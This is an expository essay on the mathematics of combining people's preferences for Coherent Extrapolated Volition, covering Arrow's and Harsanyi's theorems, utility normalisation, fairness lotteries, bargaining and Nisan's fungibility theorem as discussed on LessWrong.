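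### Arrow's theorem and the March 2013 discussion

In March 2013 an anonymous LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, argued that an impossibility theorem threatens CEV. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet four fairness criteria and always produce a transitive result. VNM utilities, unlike rankings, reflect how strongly people prefer one thing to another, but *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) proved that the impossibility extends to them if the method must also be continuous. The impossibility does not extend to VNM utilities without the continuity requirement.

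The post confused this requirement with the VNM continuity axiom, which is about one person's preferences among lotteries. Schmeidler and Kalai's condition is about the method of aggregation and requires, roughly, that a slight change in people's utility functions change the result only slightly.

Two commenters, Nisan and Qiaochu Yuan, explained how the result affects a sum of utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai assume that a utility function has no meaningful zero point or unit, so anyone who wants to add utilities must first normalise them. Nisan pointed out that a normalisation based on each person's best or worst outcome changes when the list of outcomes changes. In the example of Ann and Bob's holiday, suppose that Davos is added to the list, that Bob likes it exactly as little as Cardiff, and that Ann detests it, putting it at −9 on her old scale. Normalising her utilities to run from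 0 to 1 again moves her utilities for the other three cities closer together.

| | Ann before | Ann after | Bob | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.4 | 1.15 | 1.375 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Davos | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The AI switches from Bangkok to Amsterdam, which is Bob's favourite and was Ann's least favourite until Davos joined the list. Nobody's preferences among the original three cities have changed, and nobody wants to go to Davos. An AI could avoid switching by never changing the list of outcomes, but its choices would then depend on which terrible outcomes the list included.

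Yuan thought Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's, and noted that the problem disappears if we treat the numbers in a utility function as meaningful, though utility monsters then return. If the numbers aren't meaningful, rescaling one person's utility function should never affect the rule. A result of Mongin's confirms that such a rule must be a dictatorship if it works for all VNM utility functions, satisfies the strongest condition in the table of signs, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those options. If Ann and Bob both had positive weights and disagreed, we could reverse the result by multiplying one person's utilities by a large enough number.

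Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if we add utility functions and ignore scaling. The commenter gwern answered that people would have a large incentive to become utility monsters, much as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes if they can get away with it. Yuan suggested brainwashing a group of people into holding arbitrary values and then turning them into utility monsters.

Yudkowsky accepted that the choice of scale was the main difficulty, and described a trade with a machine that wants only paperclips. If the machine gained a star's worth of paperclips for every small, happy being that Yudkowsky gained, he would want to refuse the trade as unfair, even though it left him better off. He suggested that the right scale might depend on equal amounts of matter affected.

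His other idea was an auction in which every participant has the same amount of money to spend. Multiplying a participant's utility function by a thousand would not let them buy anything more, so there would be no utility monsters. He also thought participants might have to pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. If so, removing an outcome that was never going to win could rightly change what people pay, and therefore which outcome wins. On this view, the dependence on irrelevant options that Nisan and Yuan described is not always a fault.

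Mennen asked why Yudkowsky's objection to the paperclip trade would rule out maximising a weighted sum in which the paperclip maximiser has a tiny weight, or none. It doesn't, but Yudkowsky wanted a reason to choose one weight over another, and the theorem does not give one. With an auction, we might know the weights only after seeing who had bought what.

### Who gets a weight?

Mennen assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. An AI that took its values from whoever was alive at the time would be inconsistent, because it would want to stop its later self from serving a different population. Mennen notes that the theorem would still apply to a changing population, but that people, and possibly the AI, would then have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to make the total more favourable to themselves.

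A commenter asked which people should count, and imagined a disaster that left only "amoral savages" alive, in which case the AI should sometimes overrule everyone living. One answer was to count everyone alive at the singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human abilities. But this rewards people for having many children who share their values and, as another commenter pointed out, for killing people who don't share them. If human minds could be copied, someone who made a trillion copies of themselves would leave eight billion other people with less than 1 per cent of the votes.

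Another commenter in the discussion proposed reducing the weight of anyone who kills or has children in order to influence the count, but called this a "dumb solution" and admitted to not knowing how to define the necessary sense of justice for a machine. The same commenter thought it would probably be fine to include everyone who has ever lived, because people from the past would probably learn to reject slavery once the AI extrapolated their wishes. Somebody else observed that democracies create similar incentives and survive them, because murdering the other side's voters is not a practical way to win power in the United States. The stakes are much higher with an AI, though, and the same person suggested that the equivalent might be a nuclear attack on Russia just before the singularity.

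The simplest way to remove the incentive is to choose a date that has already passed. One reply suggested counting everyone alive when the commenter asked the question. Nobody could then add people to the count, but someone could still gain by changing the preferences of those already in it, unless the AI also used their preferences as of that date. People born later would have no weight of their own, so the AI would protect them only to the extent that the people counted, after extrapolation, cared what happened to them.

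## Must a fair way of combining wishes maximise expected utility?

Axiom 1 requires people to be VNM-rational, so that they have utility functions to add up, and the AI to be VNM-rational, so that it has a utility function for the sum to match. Relaxing the requirement on people changes the theorem less than one might expect. The requirement on the AI is more controversial, because fairness often seems to require a lottery, and an AI that maximises expected utility never needs one.

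### People without utility functions

Extrapolation might make people VNM-rational. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defended the first demand differently, arguing that only VNM-rational agents have coherent preferences. On this view, anyone who wants to aggregate human preferences must assume that people have underlying VNM-rational preferences, which their decisions follow imperfectly. Someone replied that people can have coherent preferences that don't combine well with probabilities.

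People often cannot rank two options, which violates completeness. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops completeness and keeps the other axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity. Each person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and finds A at least as good as B only if A has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose Ann's functions give Bangkok utilities from 0.5 to 0.9, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. She prefers Bangkok to a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 60 per cent chance of Amsterdam, but she cannot rank Bangkok against the same gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 30 per cent chance of Amsterdam.

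Danan and colleagues prove that a form of Harsanyi's theorem still holds when each person has a set of utility functions. If the AI finds A at least as good as B whenever everyone does, then, under a technical condition, the AI also has a set of utility functions. Each function in the AI's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, plus a constant, with no negative weights.

If we give Ann and Bob equal weights, Bangkok's total is between 0.9 and 1.3, while the other two cities have totals of 1. The AI can keep all these totals, but then it cannot rank Bangkok against the other cities. It can also keep only the highest and choose Bangkok, which settles a question that Ann has left open. The theorem allows both. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) argues that such rules overlook some natural kinds of unanimity, and studies a dual condition. Roughly,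 this condition requires every combination of people's possible utility functions to count in at least one of the AI's utility functions, so the AI could not discard Ann's lower figures.

### One slice of pie for six people

Another commenter on Mennen's post imagined six people who all want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fairest. But an AI that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the roll to all six of its outcomes, because the roll's expected utility is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest of them. If five people would get 1 unit of utility from the pie and the sixth would get 1.2, a plain sum favours giving it to the sixth, for a total of 1.2, over rolling the die, for an expected total of about 1.03. The commenter thought that most ways of aggregating preferences violate Axiom 1 rather than Axiom 2, and that this is "not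 inherently horrible".

The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate it in *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is 1 whether a doctor tosses a coin or picks the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

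Harsanyi replied in 1975 that we should follow "higher standards of rationality" when we act for others than when we act for ourselves. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are, and he did not believe they included the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that Harsanyi's conditions forbid society to be more cautious about risk than its members, which is an odd consequence of a higher standard.

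Harsanyi also argued that a second lottery would add nothing, because chance had already determined which patient each of them would be. According to Mongin and Pivato, Simon Grant and colleagues countered in 2010 that a lottery over who one is need not obey the same axioms as a lottery over what one gets. The second patient could also reply that the supposed first lottery left them with no chance of this kidney.

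The philosopher John Broome suggested including fairness in the description of the outcomes. Suppose the patient who misses out has a utility of 0 after a fair toss, but −0.2 if the doctor picked the other patient without tossing. The toss then has a total of 1 and picking has a total of 0.8, so an AI that maximises the sum will toss the coin. This suits CEV reasonably well, since the AI would value fair procedures as much as people do after extrapolation. But if nobody minded how the doctor chose, the AI would be indifferent between tossing and picking.

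Bradley and Stefánsson agree that we have to describe outcomes carefully, but doubt that this alone answers Diamond, because the new descriptions may lead to contradictions. For example, "the first patient gets the kidney without a lottery" cannot result from a lottery, yet the VNM axioms require preferences over lotteries that could produce any outcome. Their solution lets people value chances for their own sake. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss is worth 1.2 in total. The AI can then add up what each option is worth to people and still prefer the toss, but people no longer have ordinary expected-utility preferences.

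We can also keep people's utility functions and change how the AI combines them. An AI that multiplies the two patients' *expected* utilities scores the toss at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and picking either patient outright at 1 × 0 = 0. This AI satisfies unanimity, unlike the earlier one that multiplied utilities outcome by outcome, because anything that raises both expected utilities raises their product. It violates only Axiom 1. Mongin and Pivato describe a more general formula of this kind, which Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal derived in 1992 by replacing independence with a weaker condition and a preference for randomising.

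The difficulty is that the AI keeps tossing the coin. If the coin favours the first patient, handing over the kidney now scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so the AI tosses again. To stop, it has to take into account that the second patient has already had a chance. The economist Mark Machina made a similar argument about a mother who would rather draw lots than choose which of her two children gets a present. She can sensibly refuse when the child who loses asks for another draw, but only because she remembers the first one.

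Egalitarians disagree about whether a lottery makes things fairer. Mongin and Pivato compare giving two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, but always leaves a larger gap between them. An egalitarian who cares about equal chances will prefer the toss, while one who cares only about equal outcomes will prefer the certain option.

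### Judging a rule before the choices arise

Mennen replied to the pie example by suggesting different axioms. The AI would no longer have to be VNM-rational, but the unanimity axiom would apply to its overall rule for making choices. Whatever probabilities we assign to the choices the AI might face, no other rule should give everyone a higher expected utility.

A commenter asked how this would exclude maximin, the rule of choosing whatever is best for the person who does worst. In Mennen's example, person x has utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for outcomes A, B and C, and person y has utilities of 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C.

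| Choice | Maximin picks | Utilities (x, y) | The sum picks | Utilities (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | 1, 1 | A | 0, 4 |
| B or C | B | 1, 1 | C | 4, 0 |
| Expected in advance | | 1, 1 | | 2, 2 |

Both people would therefore want the AI to use the sum. Mennen was "pretty sure" that the new axioms would lead to the same conclusion as the old ones, but did not prove it.

x has reason to accept the argument only while x does not know which choice is coming. Once x knows the choice is between A and B, x expects 0 from the sum and 1 from maximin. Maximin can also avoid the loss if the AI applies it to a complete plan. Choosing A in the first case and C in the second gives each person an expected utility of 2, so a planner who wants to help whoever expects least will choose that plan too. The example counts against applying maximin to one choice at a time, but not against caring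 most about the worst-off person's prospects.

### Paperclips, staples and the alternative of fighting

Another objection treats the AI as the result of a bargain. One agent has a utility of 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. A second agent has the same utility function for staples. Without the AI they would probably fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. The commenter who proposed the example wanted the AI to leave nobody with lower expected utility than they would have without it.

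If the AI makes paperclips for certain, the staple agent gets 0 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. The paperclip agent loses the same amount if the AI makes staples for certain. An even lottery gives each agent 0.5, and any lottery with a chance of paperclips between 30 and 70 per cent leaves neither agent worse off than fighting would. But a weighted sum cannot favour such a lottery. If the paperclip agent has the larger weight, the AI makes paperclips for certain. If the weights are equal, the AI is indifferent between the even lottery and making either product for certain.

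Plotting each Pareto optimal option by the expected utility it gives each agent produces the Pareto frontier, which here is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A weighted sum of the utilities is highest either at one end of the line or equally at every point on it. The difficulty would disappear if each agent's utility were the square root of its share of the universe. The frontier would then curve outwards, and a sum with equal weights would be highest at an even split. One commenter similarly said that reflective people would not have such all-or-nothing preferences.

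Another reply was that the requirement is unreasonable. Somebody who gets most of their utility from keeping a slave would be worse off if the AI freed the slave, so the requirement protects the slaveholder. The commenter who proposed the requirement answered that fairness can lead to the same problem even without the comparison with fighting.

Commenters in the thread also discussed letting a coin toss determine the AI's utility function, a solution one of them attributed to Yudkowsky. The AI maximises paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. Each agent expects 0.5 before the toss, and the AI is VNM-rational whichever way the coin lands. Agents can use a procedure of this kind to reach any point on the Pareto frontier that they agree on.

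A critic accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to work out the fair lottery themselves and the resulting AI does not embody their joint preference, since it pursues only paperclips or only staples. Someone else asked what a "joint preference" meant. This may hardly matter to the two agents, since each cares about its chances and the toss provides them. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) takes a related approach. It models a planner who chooses at random and has no single preference over social outcomes, and argues that this gives Diamond the lottery he wanted. The machine then satisfies Axiom 1 after the toss, but the agreement that created it does not.

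How much this matters depends on whether CEV is a form of altruism or a bargain. The commenter with the paperclip example thought it was a bargain, because an altruist could extrapolate their own wishes, which would include concern for others. People who expect to lose from an AI project have a reason to shut it down, and some of them may be able to. Someone replied that the AI could still make some people worse off, as long as those people couldn't tell in advance that they would lose. The first commenter answered that these people would have to be unable to tell even if they knew every detail of the design. Otherwise they could study the design and try to stop the project if they found they would lose.

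The other side expected that the AI would in practice leave nobody worse off, but did not want to make this a rule because it would tie the AI too closely to the status quo. Yudkowsky's paper gives some support to both views. He did not think the programmers deserved a larger vote than anyone else, which suggests he had a fair agreement in mind. But he also imagined a man called Dennis who says it would be fair for him to own the world, and he answered that the programmers should not listen to such arguments. An AI that guaranteed everyone what they could win in a fight would have to listen to Dennis if he had a large enough army.

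### When a weighted sum describes the result

Nisan, one of the commenters who discussed Arrow's theorem, gave a more general argument for weighted sums in *A fungibility theorem* (2013), crediting the result to Stuart Armstrong. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do in every situation it might face. Nisan wrote about one person with several conflicting values, but we can apply the same mathematics to several people. Let v₁ to vₙ be the expected utilities that a policy gives n people, and suppose that the AI can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random. Then every Pareto optimal policy maximises

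c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative and not all zero. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, like De Meyer and Mongin's.

This is a better argument for Axiom 1 than an appeal to what rational agents do, because it does not assume that the AI has a utility function. If the AI's policy does not maximise any weighted sum, some other policy would be better for someone and worse for no one. In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky was unsure whether to accept Armstrong's theorems at face value, but found it hard to see why agents would refuse to move to the Pareto frontier if none of them was cheated.

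But a method can match the results of a weighted sum without using one. John Nash proposed that bargainers choose whatever maximises the product of their gains in utility over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide either 100 loaves or 100 cakes, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each person's utility is the square root of the number of loaves or cakes they receive, except that Ann's utility for cakes is twice the square root.

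Nash's rule splits the loaves evenly, and the cakes too, because doubling Ann's utility doubles the product for every split. A weighted sum can match either result, but no fixed weights match both, because Ann's weight must equal Bob's for the loaves and be half of Bob's for the cakes. With equal weights, Ann would get 80 of the cakes.

Nisan's theorem implies that Ann and Bob could do better if they planned ahead. Suppose they are equally likely to face either division. Even splits give Ann an expected utility of 10.6 and Bob 7.1. If Ann instead took 30 loaves when they divided the loaves and 64 cakes when they divided the cakes, she would expect 10.7 and Bob 7.2. They could get this kind of gain by bargaining once over the whole policy, and their policy would match a single set of weights. But the weights would depend on how likely they thought each division was. Wei Dai and other commenters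 made this point, and Nisan added it to the post, noting that it is unclear whether an agent should use its past beliefs or its present ones.

One commenter asked why anyone would use Nash's rule to find the best option, work out which weights favour it, and then build an AI to find it again by maximising the weighted sum. It would be simpler to program the AI to use Nash's rule. Nisan and Wei Dai agreed that an agent need not calculate expected values to choose a policy that happens to maximise a function. A commenter on Mennen's post said that claiming every Pareto optimal method reduces to a weighted sum is like claiming every computation that outputs an integer above 1 reduces to multiplying primes.

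That comment was about parliamentary models, which Nick Bostrom proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In these models, delegates for each theory bargain and vote on what to do. For CEV, the delegates could represent people instead. The LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author suggested that a version of CEV inspired by this model might avoid some objections to theories that define a person's good by what an ideally informed adviser would want.

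Mennen guessed that a parliament would violate Axiom 1, and said that, depending on how the bargaining worked, it might not even choose consistently between the same two options. But a parliament has a practical advantage, because its designers don't need to know anybody's utility function, only to have delegates who can decide how to vote. If its decisions are Pareto optimal, a weighted sum could describe them afterwards, but the designers could not use this sum to build the parliament.

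Pareto optimality is also a weak test of a method that will sometimes make mistakes. A commenter on Nisan's post gave an example with ten values, which we can treat as ten people. The first option gives one person 100 and the others nothing. The second gives that person 99.99 and the others 50 each, and the third gives that person 99.98 and the others 45 each. The first option is Pareto optimal, but the third is not, because the second is better for everyone. A method that usually picks the third may well be preferable to one that always picks a Pareto optimal option but often picks the first.

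### Yudkowsky's rules for agreement

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper does not describe an ordinary expected utility maximiser. It gives agreement more weight when people feel strongly and have settled views, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. A weighted sum can reflect this. If sixty people would each gain 0.1 units of utility and ten would each lose 1, the losses outweigh the gains by 10 to 6.

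The paper also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not push people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. This difference is harder to express with one weighted sum, which ranks outcomes the same way whether the AI causes or allows them.

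An AI could use a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. Suppose it considers all weights for which neither Ann nor Bob counts more than twice as much as the other, and acts only if every resulting sum is higher if it acts. If Ann would gain 3 units and Bob would lose 1, the AI acts, because Ann's gain outweighs Bob's loss even when his weight is double hers. If Ann would gain only 1.5, the AI does nothing. But if Ann already had those 1.5 units at Bob's expense, the AI would not take them away. The AI respects unanimity and independence but gives up completeness, and what it does depends on where it starts. Danan and colleagues show that an aggregate with incomplete preferences can take this form even when every individual's preferences are complete.

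When people's future wishes are hard to predict because they have not yet made up their minds, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave their options open. An expected-utility maximiser may do this too. If people are equally likely to end up wanting X or Y, acting now has an even chance of being right, and waiting is better if the delay does little harm. But when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the problem alone instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Axiom 1 requires a ranking even in such cases, though the ranking could put shutting down first.

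These rules need not conflict with Axiom 1 if they only govern a first stage. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a process for finding out what humanity would want to replace it with. In a late addition to the paper, he decided that his rules about agreement might not belong in that process. He worried that requiring compromise at the start would make it too hard to remove later, and he wanted humanity to be able to rewrite the process entirely if agreement was strong enough.

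If the replacement is an AI with a utility function, Mennen's theorem applies to that AI regardless of how the first stage chose it. If the first stage can choose at random and its choice is Pareto optimal, Nisan's theorem also applies to the choice of replacement, so some weighted sum would favour the same choice. But Yudkowsky's list of possible replacements also includes a legislative procedure and a constitution, neither of which needs to have a utility function.
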